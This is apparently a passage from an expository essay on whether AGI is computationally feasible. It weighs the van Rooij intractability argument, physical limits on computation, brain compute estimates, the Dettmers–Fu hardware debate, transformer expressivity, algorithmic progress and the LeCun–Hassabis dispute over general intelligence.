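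Van Rooij and colleagues set the standard low to make their conclusion stronger, since a task that is infeasible even by this standard would be very hard. But human behaviour evidently isn't a hard case by this standard. A higher standard would be closer to what people mean by human-like intelligence, but nobody has shown that human behaviour is a hard case by that standard either.

### A hard problem and an easy case of it

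Guerzhoy compares the mistake to one a student might make about satisfiability, or SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. The task is to decide whether some setting of a row of switches meets a list of conditions, such as "switch 3 is on or switch 8 is off or switch 20 is on". If P ≠ NP, no fast method solves every such list. But if no condition involves more than two switches, a fast method exists, however long the list. So the fact that SAT is NP-hard does not show that a particular list is difficult.

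The worst case can also be a poor guide to the cases people care about. According to Computational Complexity, AI and other advances in computing have already brought most of the benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, and cryptographic codes still remain unbroken.

It is unclear what it would mean for a single distribution to be intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that some program A generates human behaviour, and they allow that A runs quickly. A "learning method" that ignores all data and prints A would therefore solve AI-by-Learning for human behaviour immediately. Nobody knows how to write this method, but complexity theory counts a problem as tractable if a fast method exists, whether or not anyone has found it. Guerzhoy similarly notes that a good model exists for any particular computable function.

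NP-hardness is therefore a property of large families of cases. In practice, engineers don't know which program to print or which inductive bias would lead a learner to it. Finding out may be extremely hard, but the theorem gives no estimate of how long it will take.

### Could the proof be repaired?

Guerzhoy thinks a proof about real human behaviour could conceptually be attempted, but he sees fundamental barriers and does not claim that it would succeed. Such a proof would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, or at least of the features that make it hard to learn. It would also have to cover learners whose inductive bias happens to suit human behaviour, as the bias of convolutional networks suits photographs.

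Another approach would be to look for a part of human behaviour that nobody could learn. People can follow instructions, so perhaps they can carry out any algorithm, including a cryptographic one whose results no learner could predict. Guerzhoy sees two difficulties. People have little working memory and would need pen and paper for a long calculation. If the data included their written steps, the calculation might be easy to learn, but if it left them out, the task might be impossible for uninteresting reasons. No learner, human or machine, can learn to predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key, and people don't usually see this as a gap in human intelligence.

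He also doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms in practice. They may use only known methods or close variants of them. If the training data included code for these methods, a learner might learn them with little trouble.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour can feasibly be learned, and he accepts that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. He rejects the claim that the real task must be at least as hard as Dr. Ingenia's. Perfect data makes her task easier than the one real engineers face, but having to cope with any distribution makes it harder, and the paper does not compare the two effects.

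### The restatement of 2026

Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct answer to Guerzhoy. Van Rooij and Guest (2026) do not discuss his objection in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*. They restate the original conclusion more strongly, writing that the Sun will die before machine learning produces AGI. They also argue that no current system can have a person's broad abilities, because engineers built each one in months or years and the theorem requires vastly longer.

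Their article adds some evidence that doesn't rely on the theorem. Researchers who analyse computational models of human abilities such as planning or communication find that the models are either tractable but limited to a narrow domain, or general but intractable. Van Rooij and Guest conclude that science has no tractable account of any broad human ability. This may well be true of explicit theories in psychology. But a neural network can perform a task without anyone having a theory of how people perform it, so the lack of tractable theories is not evidence that neural networks are limited.

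Van Rooij and Guest similarly argue that nobody can automate cognitive science, because generating theories of the mind is itself intractable. They accept that this also limits human scientists, since science is a cognitive activity, and they recommend slow, careful work on theories. But scientists have produced good theories in many fields without a method guaranteed to work in every case. If human researchers can make progress on a problem that is intractable in general, its intractability doesn't rule out a machine doing the same.

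Some of their advice to psychologists holds even without the theorem. They warn that a system can predict behaviour without explaining it, and compare this to tide tables, which were accurate long before anybody understood the pull of the Moon. An AI system could match what people do by very different means. Psychologists therefore have good reason to be cautious about using chatbots as models of the mind, but this doesn't suggest that engineers will fail to build such a system.

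### The argument from human origins

If producing human-level language is infeasible, the existence of people needs explaining. As the first section described, Guerzhoy argues that either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth, and prefers to doubt P ≠ NP. But a problem that is hard in general can have easy cases, and evolution may have solved one of those.

Another reason to resist his choice is that P = NP would not explain how evolution solved the problem, although it would remove a reason to think the problem intractable. If P equalled NP, according to Quanta Magazine (2023), some algorithm would make it trivial to solve enormous sudoku puzzles, break the best encryption and automate mathematical proofs. But evolution would still work by mutation and selection, not by that algorithm, and it would still be unable to learn large parity functions, because Feldman's result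 does not depend on P ≠ NP.

Evolution could also have used an exponential amount of computation, which is feasible if the problem is small enough. Cotra's estimate of evolution's computation, 10⁴¹ FLOP, is about 2¹³⁶. If trying one possibility took one operation, that would be enough to try every setting of 136 on/off switches. The Grok 4 training run, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would be enough for about 89 switches. These numbers are only illustrative, since testing an animal takes far more than one operation, but they show how evolution could solve a problem that is too large for engineers, without P = NP or a miracle.

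So Guerzhoy's dilemma is mainly a problem for sceptics who hold that producing human-level language is intractable for *any* physical process. Van Rooij and colleagues make a narrower claim, about learning from samples of behaviour. Evolution had no human behaviour to copy and no target, so any other species with equally broad intelligence would have counted as a success. Dr. Ingenia has to match people in particular, using only a record of what they do. Van Rooij and colleagues can therefore consistently accept that people evolved and still claim that nobody can imitate them by machine learning.

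The difference also limits what the theorem could establish, even if it covered human behaviour. Dr. Ingenia can do any calculation she likes, including a simulation of evolution, but her samples are her only information about people. Real engineers could also use brain scans or the human genome, which might work even if imitation from samples alone were infeasible.

A child is a closer comparison than evolution. Children become human-like over about twenty years by experiencing situations, observing other people and trying things out. If premise 2 of the argument from brains is correct and simulating a brain takes a practical amount of computation, then simulating a newborn would be a feasible way to learn human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that thought is computation, so they can't easily rule this out.

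The comparison isn't exact, because a child can ask questions and see the results of its own actions, whereas Dr. Ingenia only receives samples. A newborn brain also has a structure that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce. The example suggests that human behaviour can be learned from a suitable starting point, but it doesn't show how engineers could find one.

### Measured progress

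Van Rooij and colleagues say that the performance of AI systems "cannot scale up", meaning that systems may cope with simple situations, but the resources needed for complex ones grow astronomically. The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete is some evidence about this claim.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures it with a "time horizon". It collects tasks, mostly in software, and finds out how long skilled people take on each one. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The first four figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, and the other two are later METR estimates.

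| Model | Date | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

In March 2026, METR corrected its values for recent models downwards by up to 20 per cent, so some of the January figures are probably a little high. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, because it has too few tasks of that length, and it did not regard its June 2026 results for the later model GPT-5.6 Sol as robust. Even so, the horizon grew at least 270-fold in three years.

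The computation used for training rose over the same period, but apparently not astronomically. Epoch estimates that it grows fivefold a year for leading language models, which amounts to a factor of 125 in three years. If the computation required had doubled with every extra hour of task length, going from a few minutes to 16 hours would have taken about 60,000 times as much. This comparison is rough, because developers don't publish the figures for most of these models and have also spent more on running them.

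These results count against the forecast. If systems made by learning could handle only trivially simple situations, they should not have been able to do tasks that take a skilled person two working days. The results don't refute the theorem, which concerns the worst case over all distributions as n, the number of bits needed to describe a situation, grows without limit. No finite set of test results could refute such a statement, and a task's length in hours is not the same as n.

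METR's tasks are also a small and unusual sample of what people do. They have clear goals and results that somebody can score, unlike raising a child or settling a quarrel. A 50% success rate would be unacceptable in many jobs. Developers now train models partly by rewarding correct results, so these systems learn from more than examples of human behaviour.

The tasks also measure competence, whereas the theorem concerns resemblance to humans. Van Rooij and colleagues usually write "human-like or human-level" as if the two went together, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster is above human level and not very human-like, because it plays moves that no person would consider. A system could do most human work and still differ from people in ways that careful psychological tests would reveal. That would confirm their view of AI as a model of the mind but refute their forecast about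 AGI.

If time horizons stopped growing, that would not confirm the theorem either. Developers might have run short of money, data or good training tasks, or might need a different method, and none of these would show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

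## Telling hardware limits from algorithmic limits

Engineers can often overcome a shortage of computing power by spending money, so it matters which limits on AI come from hardware. One test is to imagine running the same method on a machine with 1,000 times the speed and memory. If the limit disappears, it was a hardware limit, but if it hardly changes, it probably comes from the method or the problem.

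The effect of the faster machine depends on how the cost grows with the size of the problem.

| Cost of a problem of size n | Largest problem the faster machine can handle |
|---|---|
| Proportional to n | 1,000 times as large |
| Proportional to n² | About 32 times as large |
| Proportional to n³ | 10 times as large |
| Proportional to 2ⁿ | About 10 elements larger |

The last row describes the on/off switches from the first section. Even a machine a million times faster could handle only about 20 more switches.

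Several tasks from earlier sections give different results.

| Task | Effect of the faster machine | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Complete chess tables for eight pieces | Probably enough, since there are only about 90 times as many positions as with seven | Hardware |
| A complete solution of chess | Takes a million times the age of the universe instead of a billion | Hardware |
| Repeating evolution, by Cotra's estimate | Still falls short by a factor of 2 × 10¹¹ | Hardware, for that method |
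| AIXItl | Can consider programs about 10 bits longer | Algorithmic |
| Solomonoff's exact predictions | None | Algorithmic |
| Opening a lock with a thirty-digit code | None, because the learner is short of attempts | Algorithmic |

The second and third rows show that the test can mislead. A thousandfold gain is far too small for either task, but each needs a fixed amount of computation, so a large enough machine could do either, if physics allows such a machine to exist.

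### What physics allows

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found a minimum for the energy that a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit:

E ≥ k_B T ln 2,

where T is the temperature in kelvins and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains the reasoning. The laws of motion never merge two different physical states into one, so the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere. If it ends up in the random motion of molecules, entropy rises by at least k_B ln 2.

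Current chips use far more energy than this minimum. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, draws about 1,000 watts and can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Each operation therefore takes about 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules, enough to erase 150 million bits at Landauer's minimum. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers requires far fewer erasures than that.

Landauer's minimum applies only to operations that lose information, so it doesn't limit all computation. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any computation using only reversible steps, which in principle need not give off any heat.

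In 1962, Hans-Joachim Bremermann argued that no system, living or artificial, can process more than about 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of its mass. The usual modern form of his limit is mc²/h, where m is the mass, c the speed of light and h Planck's constant. This gives about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for one kilogram. Lloyd notes that critics accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the uncertainty relation between energy and time.

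Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, relies instead on a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin about how quickly a quantum system can move from one distinguishable state to another. A computer with average energy E can perform at most

2E / πħ operations per second,

where ħ is h divided by 2π. If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer were available as energy, E would be mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the limit would be 5.4258 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each processor then has less energy and runs more slowly.

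Nobody knows how to build such a machine, and it would hold as much energy as a 21-megaton bomb releases. Lloyd explains that ordinary computers are so much slower because nearly all their energy is locked up in the mass of their particles, and because they use billions of electrons to store one bit.

Memory has a physical limit too. Lloyd calculates that his one-litre computer could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits. If labelling a chess position took one operation, the computer could label every legal position in under a microsecond, but it could store less than a trillionth of the labels.

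### Every program of 24 bytes

We can use these bounds to work out how far exhaustive search, which tries every program up to some length, could get on the best hardware that known physics allows. Lloyd's computer could perform about 1.7 × 10⁵⁸ operations in a year, and there are about 1.3 × 10⁵⁸ strings of 193 bits. So if trying a program took only one operation, the computer could try every program of 193 bits, or about 24 bytes, in a year.

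In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), Lloyd applied the same theorem to the observable universe and found that it can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since it began.

| Computer | Operations | Longest programs it could search exhaustively |
|---|---|---|
| One kilogram, for a year | 1.7 × 10⁵⁸ | 193 bits, or 24 bytes |
| One kilogram, for 1,000 years | 1.7 × 10⁶¹ | 203 bits, or 25 bytes |
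| The mass of the Earth, for a year | 10⁸³ | 276 bits, or 34 bytes |
| The observable universe, since it began | 10¹²⁰ | 399 bits, or 50 bytes |

Even the smallest chess programs take up a few hundred bytes. A quantum computer would not help much. Lov Grover's algorithm finds an item among N possibilities in about √N steps, which would at best double the lengths in the table, and no quantum method can do better if it can only test the possibilities.

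Exhaustive universal search therefore fails on any hardware. Bremermann similarly wrote in 1962 that problems with vast numbers of possibilities would need refinements and tricks, not just more data processing.

Training a neural network is a different kind of search. A small language model might have a billion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each, so there are 2 to the power of 16 billion possible versions. But training it on 20 billion words or parts of words takes only about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single B200 running at a fifth of its peak speed could do in three days. Training is so much faster than trying every version because calculus gives the direction in which to adjust all the numbers at once to reduce the error, though this doesn't guarantee finding the best version.

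### Brains and chips

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated the computation a machine would need to perform tasks as well as the brain does. One of his four methods starts from what neurons and their connections do, and gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, he considered it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and put the chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent.

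The table compares these numbers with B200 chips running at their peak speed.

| Brain's computation in FLOP per second | B200 chips needed | Power used by the chips | Compared with a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 1/225 of a chip | 4.4 watts | About a fifth |
| 10¹⁵ | About half a chip | 440 watts | 22 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 44 | 44 kilowatts | 2,200 times |
| 10²¹ | 440,000 | 440 megawatts | 22 million times |

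Another of Carlsmith's methods makes the last row look doubtful. Landauer's formula limits a 20-watt brain at body temperature to 6.7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second. If the brain did the equivalent of 10²¹ FLOP per second, it could erase fewer than seven bits per FLOP. It would then have to use close to the minimum possible energy per erasure or compute mostly in reversible steps, and neurons probably do neither.

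Memory may be a tighter limit than arithmetic. A machine that stored one byte for each of the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ connections would need 100 terabytes. A B200 chip has about 0.19 terabytes of memory, so the machine would need more than 500 of them, even if half a chip could do the arithmetic.

Still, a large data centre has ample hardware by most of these estimates. With cooling and networking, a B200 might need about 2 kilowatts, so a one-gigawatt data centre could run 500,000 of them. Their combined peak speed would be about 10²¹ FLOP per second, and they would use as much power as 50 million brains.

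Carlsmith estimates the hardware needed to run a machine with the brain's abilities, assuming somebody already has the right software. To estimate how much computation a person uses to learn over 32 years, we can multiply 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by a billion seconds, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. The Grok 4 training run used 500 times as much. If 10¹⁵ is about right, a shortage of computation doesn't explain why no machine learns as a child does. The machine may instead need a better learning method, richer experience or a better initial structure.

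### Dettmers's case against AGI

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is known for methods that let large models run on modest hardware. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that people who expect AGI treat computation as abstract and forget that it is physical.

His main example is memory. A processor has to move data to where it does arithmetic, and he writes that the resources this takes grow with the square of the distance. The delay in a plain wire does grow this way, though designers can make it roughly proportional to distance by adding amplifiers along the wire. Processors keep data in several caches made with the same technology, and the larger ones are slower because they are further from the arithmetic units. Smaller transistors reduce the resources needed for arithmetic much more than those needed to move data.

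Dettmers adds that memory now takes up almost all of a chip and that the parts that compute are "trivial in proportion". The difference is less extreme in one ordinary processor core, Intel's Skylake, where cache takes up 33 per cent and computation 21 per cent, according to a 2026 presentation at Stanford University.

A language model shows why data movement matters. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and stores each in two bytes. To produce each new word for a single user, a B200 has to read all 140 gigabytes from memory, which takes about 17 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about 0.06 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time. If 100 people use the model at once, the chip can read the parameters once for everybody, which raises the share of time spent on arithmetic to about a third. This is one reason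 why, as Dettmers notes, large models are cheap to run only with many users.

His second claim is that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models, reached their best performance for the money around 2018. In his view, later gains came from one-off features, such as units specialised for multiplying matrices, faster memory and shorter numbers. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers lets a chip do more operations, but he thinks this approach is now exhausted. He expects improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

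Nvidia's published specifications allow a partial check. Both chips in the table have fast stacked memory and specialised matrix units, and the comparison uses 16-bit numbers throughout, so shorter numbers don't affect the result.

| | V100 (2017) | B200 (2024) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 18 times |
| Bytes read from memory per second | 9 × 10¹¹ | 8 × 10¹² | 9 times |
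| Power | 300 watts | 1,000 watts | 3.3 times |
| Operations per joule | 4.2 × 10¹¹ | 2.25 × 10¹² | 5.4 times |

The B200 probably costs three or four times as much as the V100 did, so operations per dollar also rose about fivefold, which contradicts the claim that chips peaked in 2018. However, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that gains in GPU performance have generally come with higher prices and greater energy use. Dettmers is right that memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic, but it is still improving. Nvidia says that its next design, Rubin, can read 22 terabytes per second, nearly three times as much as the B200.

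Dettmers's third claim is that linear progress needs exponential resources. In DeepMind's 2022 analysis of language models, the part of the prediction error that training can remove falls roughly in proportion to C^(−0.15), where C is the computation used. Halving this error therefore takes about 100 times as much computation, and a machine 1,000 times faster would halve it only about one and a half times. But small reductions in error can make a large difference to what a model can do, so this doesn't establish how quickly its abilities improve.

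Dettmers argues that better GPUs used to offset the exponential growth in resources that scaling requires, but no longer do. In December 2025, he therefore expected only one or two more years of scaling. METR's time horizons were still growing in March 2026, with no sign of an early plateau, but the period he predicted has not ended yet.

Dettmers's essay combines different kinds of limit. Slow memory is a hardware limit, while the rate at which error falls with computation is an algorithmic limit of one method. He also says that true AGI would have to do physical work, and that data from the physical world is too expensive to collect, which is a limit on learning. None of these limits rules out AGI in principle, although his title suggests otherwise. They are reasons to expect AGI to cost too much, and a better method could change the cost estimates.

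He also argues that human brains have reached a physical limit because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support two larger ones. Even if this is right, the limit applies to mammals and not to data centres, whose energy supply doesn't depend on what one body can digest.

In an earlier forum comment, posted as tim_dettmers, he wrote that the brain does many orders of magnitude more computation than any classical computer people will ever design. The claim depends on a high estimate of the brain's computing speed. In 2015 he put it at about 10²¹ FLOP per second, a million times the figure Carlsmith thought would probably be enough.

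### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied to Dettmers's essay a few days later. Fu also leads work at the company Together AI on kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he accepts that the constraints are real but thinks current systems are far from their theoretical limits. He notes that state-of-the-art training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20 per cent of the chips' peak arithmetic capacity, and that running the finished models often uses less than 10 per cent.

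At 20 per cent utilisation, perfect software would get five times as much useful computation from the same chips. A smaller gain is more realistic. Google reported 46 per cent for its PaLM model in 2022, and returning to that level would slightly more than double the useful computation. Fu also suggests training with 4-bit numbers, which could double it again compared with 8-bit ones. Together AI claims that better design could bring "the next order of magnitude", but that would require nearly perfect utilisation and nearly the full doubling from 4-bit training.

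Dettmers and Fu are partly describing the same fact, which is that chips often sit idle until data arrives. Dettmers describes this as a bottleneck. Fu sees an opportunity to reduce the idle time, because a better kernel can reuse data while it is close to the arithmetic units. But software can't remove all the delays, so some capacity will stay unused on chips of this design.

Fu also argues that models lag behind hardware. Developers trained the models of late 2025 on older chips, and clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs had not yet affected the results. This lag is a good reason not to infer a hardware ceiling from one disappointing generation of models, although it doesn't show that the next cluster will be affordable.

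Dettmers and Fu disagree much less about how useful AI is. In a joint interview, The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), both recommended using AI agents, and Fu thought agents could already help write GPU kernels, which he regards as some of the hardest programming. In his essay, Dettmers expects AI to spread through the economy. A person could accept nearly all of Dettmers's evidence about chips and still call the systems Fu expects AGI.

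### Power, memory supply and the growth of computation

Epoch estimates that the computation used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase takes less than a year and a half. Faster chips account for only a small part of that growth. Performance per chip rose about 1.5-fold a year on average from the V100 to the B200, so developers also had to increase the number of chips, the length of training or the efficiency of their software by a combined factor of about 3.3 a year. According to the Stanford presentation, demand for computation grows faster than hardware improves, and developers respond by using more chips and training for longer.

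If the power needed for a training run started at one gigawatt and grew 3.3-fold a year, it would match the world's current electricity generation after about seven years. Dettmers is therefore right that the recent growth in computation is close to a physical limit. More efficient chips and longer runs could delay reaching that limit by some years.

Data centre construction hasn't stopped yet. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter, forecast in autumn 2026 that data centres would add 50 gigawatts of capacity in 2027. It was less sure of 2028, and called a long freeze on permits in Texas the largest risk to construction in the United States. If 50 gigawatts of B200 chips could all work on one job at a fifth of their peak speed, they could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about 12 hours, but would need nearly 300 billion years to perform the amount of computation Cotra estimated for evolution.

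Memory is also in short supply. SK Hynix, a leading maker of the fast memory in AI chips, said in October 2025 that it had already sold all the memory it would produce in 2026. New factories can remove this kind of hardware limit, although they take years to build. Removing the limit set by the physical distance between memory and processor is harder and requires a different chip design.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

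Some limits come from the structure of the model, so a faster chip doesn't remove them. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers, perhaps 80. Within a layer it handles all the words in parallel, but each layer can't start until the one before has finished. A chip 1,000 times faster gets through the 80 layers sooner but doesn't increase their number.

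William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with fixed depth and numbers of realistic precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ in a single pass. These are the problems solvable by circuits with a fixed number of layers and a moderate number of gates, each of which checks whether enough of its inputs are on. TC⁰ includes adding and multiplying large numbers. It probably excludes many problems that seem to need a long series of steps, though nobody has proved this.

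One such problem is tracking the order of five cups through a long list of shuffles. An ordinary program stores the order and updates it after each shuffle. A transformer that has to answer immediately cannot work through the shuffles one at a time, because a long enough list has more shuffles than the transformer has layers. It could instead combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand shuffles would need 10 rounds and a million would need 20. But the number of rounds grows with the list, so any fixed number of layers is too few for a long enough list, assuming that no faster method exists.

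Written intermediate steps remove this obstacle. The model writes down the order of the cups after each shuffle, so each pass only has to read the last order and apply one more shuffle. In a later paper, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of written steps can grow as a fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the tractable problems, the class P. If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the length, they gain little.

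These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit. Eighty layers might be enough for every list of shuffles that anyone would type, so a failure on a short list may be a failure of training. The proofs show that some setting of the network's parameters carries out the right procedure, but not that training will find it. With written steps, a list of 1,000 shuffles takes at least 1,000 passes, and each pass has to read the parameters from memory again.

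### How far better methods replace hardware

A better method can have the same effect as a faster machine. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given accuracy had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which innovations were responsible for a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, a figure they took from the earlier work. They trained small models with and without important innovations from this period. These innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Others they found in the literature added less than another factor of ten, so most of the 22,000-fold gain was unexplained.

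Much of the missing gain appeared when they varied the scale of training. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They estimated a gap of about 77 times at the scale of training in 2017, compared with 60 in the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Other changes, such as a newer rule for adjusting the network's parameters, gave about the same advantage at every scale.

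With this effect included, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of 6,930-fold.

| Basis of the estimate | Gain from 2012 to 2023 | Average gain per year | Time to match a machine 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovations tested or surveyed at small scale | Under 100-fold | Under 1.5-fold | More than 16 years |
| The same, plus gains that grow with scale | 6,930-fold | 2.2-fold | About 9 years |
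| Earlier estimate from published models | 22,000-fold | 2.5-fold | About 8 years |

In December 2025, Ho and other colleagues published an estimate based on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. They put the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test on one scale, to compare models that had not been given the same tests. They then compared how much computation models from different dates needed to reach the same ability. They found faster progress than earlier studies had, but their estimate was broadly consistent with those studies.

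The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Prediction error mainly reflects the network and its training, while a benchmark score also improves when developers choose better data or train a model to follow instructions. Some models learn from the output of larger ones, and their computation totals exclude what was used to train the larger models. A comparison of published models includes all these influences, but an experiment that changes one ingredient at a time excludes most of them.

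The other reason is that the saving from a method can depend on the size of the machine. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, so it helped somebody training a small model much less than a company with a large data centre. No single number of FLOP can therefore measure the invention's value. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, most of that decade's algorithmic progress came from a method that needed ever larger machines to show its full advantage.

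## The dispute of 2025 and 2026 over whether humans are general

How much computation AGI would need depends partly on how broad its abilities have to be. The usual standard is the breadth of human abilities, but some researchers deny that human intelligence is general at all. LeCun and Hassabis argued about this publicly in December 2025, and several of their arguments were already years old.

### Earlier arguments about human generality

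François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that machines would not set off a runaway cycle of self-improvement. One of his reasons was that general intelligence doesn't exist. He cited the no-free-lunch theorems and said that every mind is specialised for its own body and surroundings. He asked whether a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would ever learn to use eight arms, or survive more than a few days.

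Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied within two weeks. He gave the usual answer to the theorems, that the real universe is highly ordered. People have also walked on the Moon, although humans did not evolve to do so. A brain can need a suitable body, as the octopus example suggests, and still learn thousands of different trades.

Chollet gave a more careful account in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differed from familiar ones. On this view, skill at one task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it by adding training data or built-in knowledge.

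He called human intelligence general only in a limited sense, and one of his examples was the travelling salesman problem. People shown a set of dots can quickly draw a tour close to the shortest one. When they have to draw the longest tour instead, they do worse than the trivial rule of always going to the farthest unvisited dot.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) that researchers are wrong to use "AGI" and "human-level AI" interchangeably. A general intelligence could do everything a person can, but also many things that no unaided person can, such as multiplying two fifty-digit numbers in a second.

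### The exchange of December 2025

LeCun restarted the argument on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck*. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people's generality is an illusion. One of his examples was chess, which he said people play badly because they lack the speed and memory to explore many lines of play.

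Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but wrote that a general architecture can in theory learn anything computable "given enough time and memory (and data)". He called human brains and large AI models approximate Turing machines. He granted that Magnus Carlsen, the leading chess player of his generation, may not play perfectly, but he was impressed that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right.

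LeCun replied that the disagreement was largely about words, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*. He objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". He accepted that the brain is Turing complete in theory, meaning it could run any program given unlimited time and memory, but called it very inefficient at most computational problems. He added that a brain can represent only a vanishingly small share of all possible functions.

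In an earlier talk, LeCun said that human-level machine intelligence was possible, but that he hated the term AGI because humans are highly specialised (Columbia Engineering, *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence*). A forum post, *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, notes that he expects machines to surpass people eventually in every domain where people are intelligent. Most people would call that AGI, so the post treats the most defensible version of his view as a complaint about terminology.

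### Counting functions

LeCun's claim about functions rests on a calculation. The optic nerve from one eye has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, a visual task with a yes-or-no answer, such as detecting a face, is a table with one answer for every possible pattern of fibres.

| Fibres | Patterns, each needing an answer | Possible tables |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
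| 10 | 1,024 | About 10³⁰⁸ |
| 52 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2^(4.5 × 10¹⁵) |
| 1,000,000 | About 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ | 2^(10³⁰¹⁰³⁰) |

LeCun then assumes the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and allows 32 bits for each. That makes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, so the synapses can be in at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) states, and the brain can represent at most that many tables. He concludes that people are "ridiculously specialized".

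The arithmetic is correct. LeCun does not count the information about which neurons each synapse connects, but this hardly matters. At about 36 bits per connection, the total would rise to 6.8 × 10¹⁵ bits. The brain could then store an arbitrary table for 52 fibres instead of 51, still far short of a million.

Every finite machine fails this test by the same count. Lloyd estimated that the matter and radiation in the observable universe can hold about 10⁹⁰ bits, and a computer with that much memory could not store an arbitrary table for 300 fibres. If failing the test makes a system specialised, nothing anyone could build would be general, and the test would not distinguish a person from a thermostat. The test measures memory, so any machine with 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits of storage has the same upper limit, whether it is good at one task or at thousands.

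Almost all the missing tables also have no pattern, so a learner can only memorise them, like lists of coin tosses. LeCun himself says that most of these functions are completely random. He thinks people don't notice how much they are missing because they can't imagine it, but no other learner could find a pattern in these tables either.

Another of LeCun's examples supports his case better. He imagines a newborn fitted with a device that shuffles the fibres of her optic nerve into a fixed, random order. Each image would still contain the same information, and 2.3 megabytes would be enough to describe the shuffle. But signals from neighbouring points in the world would no longer reach neighbouring parts of her visual cortex, where most connections are local. LeCun expects she would never see as well as other people. A simple neural network that connects every input to every neuron in its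 first layer would learn equally well from shuffled and normal images.

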